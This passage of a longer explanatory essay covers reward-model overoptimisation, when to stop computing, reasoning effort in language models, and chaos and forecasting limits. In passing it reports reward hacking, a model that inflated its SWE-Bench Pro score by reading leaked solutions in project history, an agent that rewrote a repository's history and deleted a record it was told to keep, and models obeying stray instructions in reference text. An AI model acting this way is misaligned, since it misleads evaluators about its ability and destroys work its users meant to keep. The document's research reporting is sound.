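Here d measures the amount of optimisation. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The number α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's faults cancel them. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the true score peaks at 1.25 when n is about 1,400 and falls to 1.16 at n = 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

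Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them could go further before it did harm. The size of the language model being optimised made little difference to where the true score peaked, though the experiments covered only two sizes. In one test, training a reward model four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the true score, while training it once on four times as many comparisons improved the score substantially.

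Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, since they only make the chosen answer worse than estimated. Gao and colleagues think the main reason is that optimisation produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. The simulator had the same problem with the strange wings. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, it may go on rewarding length after the extra words have stopped helping.

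These experiments used models from the GPT-3 era, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the problem also occurs with newer training methods, including ones without a separate reward model. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the problem, but each round helps less than the one before.

Optimising a faulty proxy doesn't always make the true score rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimising against it is harmless. It also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who found that the true score can rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on how the errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours. Searching over prompts can cause problems too.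 In one case, changing the prompt raised a model's score from 23% to 80% on how well its explanations matched the reference ones. The model had begun to imitate their wording, but it was no more precise at identifying defects.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the amount of useful optimisation to the amount of data. In their mathematical model, the largest possible gain in true score is roughly

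gain ≈ σ × √(2 × min(K, log M))

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true quality, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons. Once K reaches about log M, the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation risks making the answers worse. This upper limit applies to every way of using the comparisons, so a cleverer training method can't get around it.

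They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, M, increased from 600 to 300,000, the best true score that best-of-n could reach rose almost exactly in line with √log M. That is very slow growth, since this 500-fold increase in M raises √log M by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a formula with log M fitted almost equally well, but one with √M fitted much worse.

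The limit is less strict than it sounds because the mathematical model treats each answer's quality as unrelated to the others'. If a reward model has already learned to distinguish good proofs from bad ones, for example, a few comparisons might provide information about thousands of answers.

### When to stop computing

A capable agent could take its own errors into account and stop searching when more search would do no good. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave a rule for this in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and related work. In simple form, it is

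value of computation = expected value of the choice after computing − expected value of the best choice now − cost of computing

The agent computes as long as some computation has a positive value, and otherwise acts.

Suppose the baker can make rolls, which bring in $50, or pastries, which are equally likely to bring in $35 or $55. Rolls are the better choice on current information, because pastries average $45. An hour with the account books would show which pastry figure is right. There is a 50% chance that the baker would then switch to pastries and gain $5, so the calculation is worth $2.50 minus the cost of the hour. If the pastries could bring in only $43 or $47, the calculation would be worthless, because the baker would make rolls either way. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), which summarizes Russell and Wefald's work, gives these two reasons not to compute: the time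 costs more than the expected gain, or the result can't change the choice.

If computing takes no time or other resources, its value under this rule is never negative, because the agent can always ignore the result. This reasoning resembles Good's argument about free information and works well when the agent understands its errors. An engineer who knows that the simulator gives one wing design in a thousand a falsely high score will treat a score of 6 as a warning, since an ordinary design scores that high only about once in a billion. By discarding such designs, the engineer can search 1,000 and get an average true quality of 3.2 instead of −2.0.

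An engineer who doesn't know about the flaw sees the scores improve and has no reason to stop. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in language model training, where the reward keeps climbing while results on other tests peak and then decline. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had the true score to compare with. In practice, finding it takes new human judgments or real-world tests, which more computation can't replace.

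Applying the rule exactly is also difficult. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, by Conitzer and Sandholm, proves that choosing the best computations is computationally hard in three basic settings. Russell and Wefald's main shortcut is to judge each computation as if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. This saves effort, but the agent can miss a pair of calculations that would change its decision only if it did both.

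Readers of the LessWrong post disagreed about how much the optimizer's curse would affect a superintelligence. One hoped it would be less of a problem than it is for humans. Another expected it to be just as serious, because the world will always be more complex than any model of it. Some errors will remain for that reason, but they needn't be as large. A better engineer might read the simulator's equations, work out which wings they don't cover, and test one of those in a wind tunnel before trusting the scores.

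## Longer reasoning in language models

People who use language models decide every day when to stop computing. Current models write out a chain of reasoning before answering, and most providers let users set the reasoning effort, for example to low, medium, high or extra high. Raising the level makes the model think for longer and, when it works as an agent with tools, plan more and use the tools more often. Unlike training against a reward, it doesn't change the model itself.

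Companies build this setting in different ways. Qwen3 interrupts the reasoning when it reaches a budget, while DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4 with different penalties for length. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that such training does not guarantee that a higher effort level will do at least as well as a lower one on every task.

Longer reasoning can help a lot when the question contains everything needed to answer it. On problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna got 25% right without reasoning and 97% at extra high reasoning effort. Reasoning let the model work out what the given facts imply, but it could not have supplied a fact the model had never seen, such as a phone number.

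### The data processing inequality

Suppose a model's training data mention that a certain botanist was born in March but never give the day. The best the model can do is pick one of 31 days, which will be right about 3% of the time however long it thinks. A theorem called the data processing inequality makes this point general: processing data can't increase the information they contain about something else. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, apply it to language models:

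information in the answer ≤ information in the reasoning ≤ information in the trained model

Information here means how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in this case about the fact in question. If there are m equally likely answers and the trained model holds I bits of information about which is correct, then

chance of a wrong answer ≥ 1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m

For a birthday with 365 possibilities and no information, the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. This is only a lower limit, and the true rate is 99.7%. The limit holds for every way of thinking without outside help, including generating a thousand answers and choosing the most common.

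The inequality does not, however, rule out gains from longer reasoning when the data determine the answer but finding it takes calculation. The number 8,633 completely determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so anyone who sees the number has, in the mathematical sense, all the information about them. Most people still have to calculate to find them. A limited reasoner can therefore extract more from the same data by computing for longer.

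Zhao and colleagues call a task compute-limited if the model has the information but hasn't fully used it, and information-limited if the information is missing. They tested GPT-5 mini in both situations by giving it a search tool or withholding it on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. With the tool, more thinking raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, the model used nearly 20 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) when it thought more, but got no more questions right.

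Longer reasoning may fail to help when a model lacks facts it needs, and a search tool helps with this. Longer reasoning also gives a model more opportunity to fixate on an irrelevant detail, and removing that detail helps. Finally, a model's output is partly random, so the same model at the same effort can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Repeating the test many times averages out this variation.

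### Questions of fact

Zhao and colleagues tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions without letting them look anything up. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say they didn't know. Longer thinking did not consistently improve most models' results. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three sets.

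The gains were mostly at the low end of the range. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro improved by more than 6 points on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when their budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, because the smaller budget often cut them off before they had finished. Doubling the budget from there brought no further improvement. GPT-5 gained a few points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, whose questions require combining several facts, but no more at high effort.

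The flat scores suggest that a little thinking already recovers most of what the models can recall. The inequality alone doesn't predict this, because it would allow large gains if the models had stored many facts they could only recall after long thought.

Longer reasoning often changed how many questions the models answered wrongly. GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300. Such increases occurred mostly because models became more willing to answer. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b moved to higher effort, 95% of its new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers, but in 93% of the cases where it stopped answering wrongly, it declined to answer instead of finding the right answer.

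In one example, gpt-oss-20b was answering a question about when a researcher had received an honour. It started with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and gave 2005 as its answer with fair confidence, which was wrong. Missing facts explain why accuracy stays flat as reasoning gets longer, but not why confidence rises. A model that could reliably detect when it lacked a fact would decline to answer, however long it had reasoned.

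### Mathematics, science and programming

Sun and colleagues tested eight models from 2026 at different effort levels. The table shows the percentage of questions or tasks that each of two of these models got right. AIME has 30 problems, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks for an agent at a computer's command line, and the version of SWE-Bench Pro used here has 44 programming tasks.

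| Test | Model | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6-luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2026 | GPT-5.6-sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6-luna | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6-sol | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6-luna | 39.3 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 62.9 | 70.8 |
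| Terminal-Bench | GPT-5.6-sol | 66.3 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.6-luna | 40.9 | 47.7 | 47.7 | 52.3 | 56.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.6-sol | 43.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 | 61.4 | 59.1 |

More reasoning effort usually helps, and the weaker model keeps improving at effort levels where the stronger one has almost stopped. On AIME, this is partly because GPT-5.6-sol already solves nearly all the problems.

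The SWE-Bench Pro scores come from a corrected version of the test. In the original, each project's history contained the official solution. GPT-5.6-sol read that solution on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high effort, and its score rose from 61% to 77%. After the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, it scored 59% at both levels. Most of the apparent benefit of higher effort therefore probably came from reading the solution. However, the test had only 44 tasks, so each score has a margin of error of about 14 points.

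In *The Reasoning Tax*, Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026) divide the gain in accuracy from reasoning by the factor by which the tokens increased, so gaining five points for five times the tokens scores 1. Across 151 runs on seven benchmarks, reasoning scored best on competition mathematics and poorly on MMLU-Pro, which they class as a test of recall. They conclude that the structure of a task predicts the benefit better than its difficulty does. That fits the distinction between missing facts and missing calculation, but their classes are rough. GPT-5.6-luna gained 26 points on GPQA Diamond, which they also class as recall.

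Their efficiency scores also show what the last steps up in effort cost:

| Model | Test | Step in effort | Tokens multiplied by about | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | AIME 2025 | medium to extra high | 2.3 | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU-Pro | medium to extra high | 5.9 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | medium to extra high | 3.3 | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPQA Diamond | high to extra high | 1.7 | +0.3 |
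| DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPQA Diamond | high to max | 2.7 | −1.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | high to max | 1.6 | +2.4 |

Wani and colleagues suggest that the two declines come from overthinking. But the 1.7-point decline on GPQA Diamond is only three or four questions, so chance could easily account for it.

### Tasks lost at higher effort

Sun and colleagues also checked which tasks each model solved. When GPT-5.6-sol went from high to extra high effort on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks and failed eight it had solved at high effort. All eight models lost some tasks between their lowest and highest effort levels.

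Random variation can produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that thinking longer damages some answers. If a model solves each of 20 tasks 60% of the time at low effort and 70% of the time at high effort, higher effort is better on every task. Yet with one attempt per task at each level, the model will on average fail 20 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 3.6 tasks at high effort that it solved at low effort, and solve 20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 5.6 that it failed at low effort. For GPT-5.6-sol, a split at least as uneven as five against eight would occur more than half the time if gains and losses were equally likely.

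Repeated runs reduce this problem but don't remove it. Sun and colleagues also examined DeepSWE, another programming test, with four runs of each of its 113 tasks at every effort level. They counted a task as lost only if all four runs at the higher level failed. Every model still lost at least one task at each step up. Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12 between high and extra high effort. However, a task that a model solves in 20% of runs at both levels has a 24% chance of looking lost by this standard. Sun and colleagues report that the losses occurred at rates comparable to chance, and they don't claim that higher effort made any particular task harder.

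A few failures do seem to come from what the model did with the extra effort. In one task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a code repository, and it passed at lower effort. At maximum effort it did more checking, but it also rewrote the repository's history and deleted a record it was supposed to keep.

If a reliable test of the result exists, users can start at the lowest effort and retry at the highest only after a failure. This strategy solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it raised GPT-5.6-sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17%. Part of the advantage comes from having a second attempt. On DeepSWE, two attempts at extra high effort solved 79.9% of tasks, compared with 76.8% for low effort followed by extra high, but cost about 60% more.

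Choosing the right level of effort in advance is harder. When the models chose their own level after reading a task, they did not consistently do better than random choice. They couldn't estimate the value of a computation well enough to apply Russell and Wefald's rule.

### Distraction by irrelevant detail

The best evidence that longer reasoning can lower accuracy comes from tests designed to cause it. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine models questions whose answer was always two, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange. They inserted up to five irrelevant remarks about probabilities, or pieces of computer code, between the statement and the question.

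Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right with little or no reasoning. With long reasoning, its accuracy fell to 85–90% when the irrelevant remarks were mathematical and to about 80% when they were code. Its reasoning often came close to the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material. OpenAI's o3 was much less affected, but had trouble with trivial questions worded like famous puzzles. One question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. Adding irrelevant remarks made o3 more accurate on these questions, apparently because the puzzle became harder to recognise.

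Another task was to predict 500 students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours had the strongest relationship with grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours, but as it reasoned for longer it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. This is a less-is-more effect much like the ones Gigerenzer describes, where one good cue predicts better than a mixture of good and poor ones. When the researchers included 8 or 16 example students with their grades in the prompt, the decline largely disappeared.

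In some experiments, Gema and colleagues set the reasoning budget themselves. In others, they let each model answer the same question five times and compared its shorter answers with its longer ones. The second method is less convincing because mistakes may cause the extra length. A model that has gone wrong may write more while trying to recover. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes this explanation for why shorter answers tend to be more accurate.

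Some results depended on whether the researchers set the reasoning budget. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the counting questions with five mathematical distractors fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers, but did not fall when the researchers set the budget. On logic puzzles, all the models did worse in their longer answers, but results were mixed when the budget was set. Claude Opus 4's counting got worse under both methods, so the extra reasoning probably did cause errors there. On ordinary arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned.

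Later work found similar problems in other models. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant text to 11 existing tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 78 to 71 with random documents and to 48 with passages written to resemble the question. Accuracy on tests with added text also fell as the reasoning got longer. Rewarding a small model during training for picking out the useful passages raised its average score on the hardest version of the tests from 25 to 33.

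*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models would obey stray instructions in a text they were supposed to use only as reference. With reasoning turned off, larger Qwen3 models tended to do worse than smaller ones. Turning reasoning on lowered the scores of models with up to about 32 billion parameters, but it could help larger models with a different design. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) notes that reasoning models often keep reasoning after reaching a correct solution and sometimes change it to a wrong one.

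No one seems to have published a rerun of Gema and colleagues' tests on the leading models of late 2026. The scores in Sun and colleagues' table mostly rise, which shows that any remaining effect is small on ordinary tests, but those tests contain few deliberate distractions.

### Forecasts of world events

Forecasting combines all these difficulties, because some relevant facts are missing and the news includes many irrelevant ones. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions about events in 2025, with and without ten news excerpts for each. One question was whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on June 13. A model correctly answered no without news, but changed its answer to yes when given excerpts about "record highs". Averaged over the six subject areas, the news lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points for the three older models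 and raised it by 3 for GPT-5, though each of these changes amounts to only a few questions.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) lets agents choose what to read. It replays the news from late December 2025 to March 2026, after the models' training data end. Each simulated day, an agent can search the articles published so far, revise its forecasts on 330 questions and see which have been settled. It has to think of the possible outcomes itself and give each a probability. The best agent, based on GPT-5.5, gave the correct outcome the highest probability on 25% of the questions.

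Goel and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at five effort levels. Accuracy rose with effort up to the high level but did not improve further at extra high. The agent made many more searches and other tool calls at high effort than at lower levels. With 330 questions, a gain of one or two points would be hard to detect, so returns may have diminished without stopping.

Much of the benefit probably came from gathering information. At extra high effort, cutting off the daily supply of new articles reduced final accuracy from 24.8% to 17.9%. In a separate test, the agent answered each question from scratch one day before the event. It got 31.2% right when it could search freely, about twice as many as when it saw only the results of a single search for the question's title. But choosing what to search for also takes reasoning, so the benefits of more information and more reasoning are hard to separate.

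The agent's 31.2% when starting afresh is also higher than the 24.8% it reached by revising its forecasts over three months, even though each forecast could use news up to the day before the event. Its old forecasts may have hurt its performance. When Goel and colleagues started several agents from the weakest agent's forecasts, none improved enough to do better than making no forecast.

A good method can partly replace reasoning effort. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditForecast, which makes a language model start from a standard quantitative model where one is available. To forecast whether a share will close above $100 on Friday, the language model might use the current price and how much it usually varies to calculate a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. It then looks for relevant news that the calculation leaves out and multiplies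 the odds by some factor for each item. News that doubles the odds makes them 2 to 4, or a probability of 33%.

Cao and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 at low, medium and high reasoning effort on 90 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. An ordinary agent that searched and reasoned freely did much worse at low effort than at the higher levels, while AuditForecast's accuracy varied less and was higher at all three. On a larger set of Polymarket questions, the smaller GPT-5.4-mini with AuditForecast had a Brier score of 0.127, better than the 0.134 of the full GPT-5.4 without it. AuditForecast's calculation works like a strong prior that the model would otherwise have to reach by reasoning each time.

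The improvement was largest for cryptocurrency prices. On sports questions, AuditForecast lowered GPT-5.4's Brier score only from 0.254 to 0.252, still slightly worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

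## Chaos, chance and missing information

Sports results are hard to forecast partly because a match can depend on how a ball bounces, which may be impossible to predict with any amount of reasoning. Other outcomes look random only because nobody recorded the facts that decided them. A poor forecasting score alone isn't enough to tell chance from missing records, but asking more questions helps only when records are missing.

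### The pinball calculation

In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, a property called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. Heninger (2023), writing for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, works through the example of an idealised pinball table. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, at least L = 5 cm apart. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

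Imagine two balls travelling side by side towards a disk, a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is curved, they hit surfaces whose slopes differ by an angle of at least d/R. Bouncing doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After they have travelled a distance L to the next disk,

new gap ≥ (2L/R) × old gap = 5 × old gap

Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so twelve bounces multiply it by about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, therefore grows to about 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should have hit the centre of the next disk could miss it.

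The same reasoning applies to any chaotic system in which errors grow at a steady rate:

predictable time ≈ (1/λ) × ln(largest tolerable error / starting error)

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which errors grow. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, the time an error takes to grow about 2.7-fold. If we count time in bounces, λ is ln 5, or about 1.6.

| Error at launch | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
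|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.9 |
| 1 micrometre | 6.2 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.4 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

A thousandfold improvement in measurement adds only ln 1,000 / ln 5 = 4.3 bounces, however good the measurement already was. Computing speed doesn't appear in the formula. Heninger says the geometry is simple enough to trace the path with a straightedge and compass.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, partly because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. This seems to be a mistake about scale. For an 80-gram steel ball moving at about a metre per second, the principle limits precision only at a scale roughly ten million times smaller than an atom, which would allow another 10 bounces to be predicted. Heat and rough surfaces would probably make prediction impossible much sooner. But a limit of 22 bounces would support Heninger's argument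 almost as well as a limit of 12.

A reader's comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, the LessWrong version of Heninger's article, makes a better objection. The calculation describes a table with no player, so it doesn't show any limit on how well someone can play. Heninger's account of professional pinball supports this. Good players catch the ball with a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, which keeps it away from the chaotic part of the table. A limit on prediction therefore limits performance only if the player can't avoid the chaos. Some ramps release extra balls after a few uses, and Heninger guesses that designers added this feature to reintroduce chaos.

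### How far ahead weather forecasts can reach

The two-week limit on weather forecasts dates from 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere. Three years later, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason to expect a limit. Errors in small weather features grow faster than errors in large ones, because a thundercloud can change completely in an hour while a large storm system takes days.

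Suppose an error takes 8 days to spread from the size of a storm system to the whole globe, 4 days to grow to the size of a storm system from a tenth of that size, 2 days for the step before, and so on. The total is 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 + ..., which stays below 16 days however small the initial error is. Meteorologists call this limit the "real" butterfly effect. Pinball has no such limit, because making the initial error a thousand times smaller always adds another four bounces to the prediction.

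Later estimates put the limit somewhat further out. Simulations that assume a perfect model suggest a limit of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Forecasts that average many simulations have had some skill up to about 23 days.

AI weather models learn from decades of records how the atmosphere changes from one step to the next, and they now beat the best physics-based models on many measures. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues describe Google's latest model in *WeatherNext 3* (2026). It can forecast about 6 hours further ahead than its predecessor, published a little over a year earlier, with the same accuracy. Forecasts traditionally improved by one day per decade, or 2.4 hours a year. WeatherNext 3 is a larger model, but it also learned from older records and uses satellite images, so extra computation and extra information probably both helped. Updating the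 forecast every hour with new satellite images adds another 2 to 3 hours for rain. Google DeepMind reports in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) that its cyclone forecasts can give an extra day of warning, which could matter a great deal to a city deciding whether to evacuate.

So even the weather, the standard example of chaos, contained predictable patterns that forecasters hadn't yet used. Earlier researchers had also underestimated how useful past records could be on their own. One estimate was that forecasting from them would take 10³⁰ years of data, but this applied only to the method of finding a past day almost identical to today. AI models use a different method and can forecast from about 40 years of data.

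Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace part of this success to a less-is-more effect. The AI model Pangu-Weather has separate versions that forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. When the researchers ran each version alone, the 24-hour one gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the hourly one for only 2.0. They argue that coarse training data hide the small, fast motions through which errors spread, while the model still learns the average effect of those motions on large-scale weather. The hourly version also has to run 24 times for each day of forecast, so its own mistakes have more chances to build up. But accuracy also fell in a simple simulated system as they added small-scale variables and shorter time steps to the training data.

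The drawback of this accuracy is that the models lack the butterfly effect. In the 24-hour version of Pangu-Weather, small errors grow at the same steady rate as larger ones. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that newer AI models, which generate many possible forecasts, also struggle to reproduce the fast early growth of small errors, though it tested only one starting date. An AI model may therefore make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is.

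The boldest claim about the limit of weather forecasting comes from *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025). The study ran Google's GraphCast model from the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 times in 2020. It compared each forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about the size of typical errors in such records. They reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases with a longer period of adjustment, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

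The method needs the later weather to find the right starting state, so these weren't real forecasts. The adjustments may also have cancelled GraphCast's own mistakes instead of correcting the records. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted states into Pangu-Weather, its error at four days fell by only 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each period. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from adjusting the starting state. Either adjustment can make a forecast fit when the outcome is already known, so a good fit doesn't show where the original error came from. They are now less sure that their 30-day result shows a longer limit on how far ahead the atmosphere can be predicted.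 The evidence so far seems to support a limit somewhat beyond two weeks for large-scale weather, but not as long as a month.

Real forecasts are still far from useful at that range. Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, report that the best systems generally do better than the average weather for the time of year up to 15 days ahead, but often do worse than it after that. On a score where that average gets 0 and a perfect forecast gets 1, the AI system of ECMWF, the European weather centre, averaged 0.03 for weeks three and four. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes its forecasts, which extend to six weeks, as experimental.

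Guan and colleagues doubled that score with a correction that takes little computation. It learns from the system's past errors and mixes in recent weather and seasonal averages. The same correction, applied to other models, won a real-time contest against 34 teams in late 2025. Like the baker's halfway forecast, it moves an unreliable estimate towards a sensible guess. Even so, a score of about 0.06 is much closer to the seasonal average's score than to a perfect forecast's.

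### Predicting how lives turn out

Researchers have no equations for the course of a human life, so they have to test how predictable it is. Matthew Salganik, Ian Lundberg and colleagues ran the largest such test, the Fragile Families Challenge, and reported it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used data from a long-running study of children born around 2000 in large American cities, many of them to unmarried parents.

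The organisers gave 160 teams data on 4,242 families, with 12,942 variables covering the period from the child's birth to age 9. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and grit (perseverance), whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it suffered, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. Teams could see the outcomes for half of the families, and the organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

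Entries were scored by R², which is 0 for predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best entries scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even these were only slightly better than the benchmark, a simple regression on four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education, her marital status at the birth, and the outcome itself or something close to it at age 9. The teams' predictions also tended to be closer to each other than to the truth, so they were mostly wrong about the same families.

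Courts need similar predictions about crime. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), Julia Dressel and Hany Farid examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They used records of about 7,000 people from Broward County, Florida, and counted a prediction as correct if it matched whether the person was arrested again within two years.

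| Method | Information used | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | a questionnaire of up to 137 items | 65.4% |
| Linear formula | age and number of previous convictions | 66.8% |
| Linear formula | seven features | 66.6% |
| More flexible, nonlinear model | seven features | 65.2% |

The company behind COMPAS objected that its risk score uses only six inputs, not 137, which makes the comparison with a two-number formula less uneven. The comparison still shows that neither a commercial product nor a more flexible model could make better predictions from these records than that formula.

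Dressel and Farid also found that the pooled answers of people recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, were about as accurate as COMPAS. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem (2020) got nearly the same result when they repeated the experiment, but algorithms did better than people on the three other data sets they tried. Algorithms also did better when both had a richer set of risk factors, so similar accuracy with a few facts is weak evidence of how people and algorithms would compare with more.

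### Why a shared plateau doesn't prove chance

Irreducible error depends on the information available, so when 160 teams get stuck at the same score, the rest isn't necessarily chance. Suppose that the recorded variables explain 20% of the variation in teenagers' grades, that unrecorded facts such as a good teacher or a sick parent explain another 50%, and that 30% is chance. The best possible method would get an R² of 0.2. It would also get 0.2 if the unrecorded facts explained nothing and chance explained 80%. A better questionnaire could raise the score to 0.7 in the first case but wouldn't raise it at all in the second. We can't tell which case we are in by comparing methods on the same records.

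The score for recidivism is just as ambiguous. If half of the defendants each had a one-in-three chance of another arrest and the other half a two-in-three chance, a forecaster who knew every defendant's exact risk would still be right only 67% of the time, about the same as the two-feature formula. But the formula could also be right 67% of the time if facts outside the court records completely determined who would be arrested again.

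The recorded variables may allow a better score than the plateau. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the teams learned from about 2,100 families with almost 13,000 variables. The data may have contained real patterns that nobody could distinguish from noise with so few cases. Faulty measurements can also limit every method. Arrest records, for instance, leave out people who reoffend without getting caught.

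Lundberg, Salganik and colleagues later interviewed 40 of the families to find out why their lives had been hard to predict. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024) separates facts that the survey could have recorded but didn't from events that happened after the last survey. If a grandparent who helped with homework dies when the child is 12, no questionnaire at age 9 could include the death. The researchers expect many predictions about people's lives to stay poor even with large data sets and complex algorithms. This seems likely for forecasts six years ahead, but the study is weaker evidence about forecasts one month ahead. Forecasters of world events face a similar mixture of missing facts and later surprises.

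Researchers can better investigate a plateau in accuracy by changing the data. If accuracy rises with more families, the plateau was partly due to too few cases. If it rises with new variables, some of what looked like chance was missing information. If neither helps, chance becomes a more likely explanation, though researchers may still have asked the wrong questions.

### Superintelligence without omniscience

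In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use chaos to argue against the assumption that a superintelligence could do almost anything. They define a superintelligence as having unlimited cognitive ability and computing power but having to obey the laws of physics. They argue that, even if the laws of nature are deterministic, a vast intellect could calculate the entire future, as the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined, only if it knew the present exactly. If its knowledge were only approximate, chaos would make the error grow until the prediction was useless.

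On this view, humans can be close to the best possible performance either because a task is so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or because it is so unpredictable that nobody can do it well, like keeping a pinball between the disks. Chess is neither that easy nor that unpredictable, and computers have been far better than people at it for decades. Heninger and Johnson accept that humans are still far from the best possible performance at many tasks.

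They also accept that chaos leaves some things predictable. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year can still say how often it rains in that month. A superintelligence could outdo people at estimating such statistics, but not always, because in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

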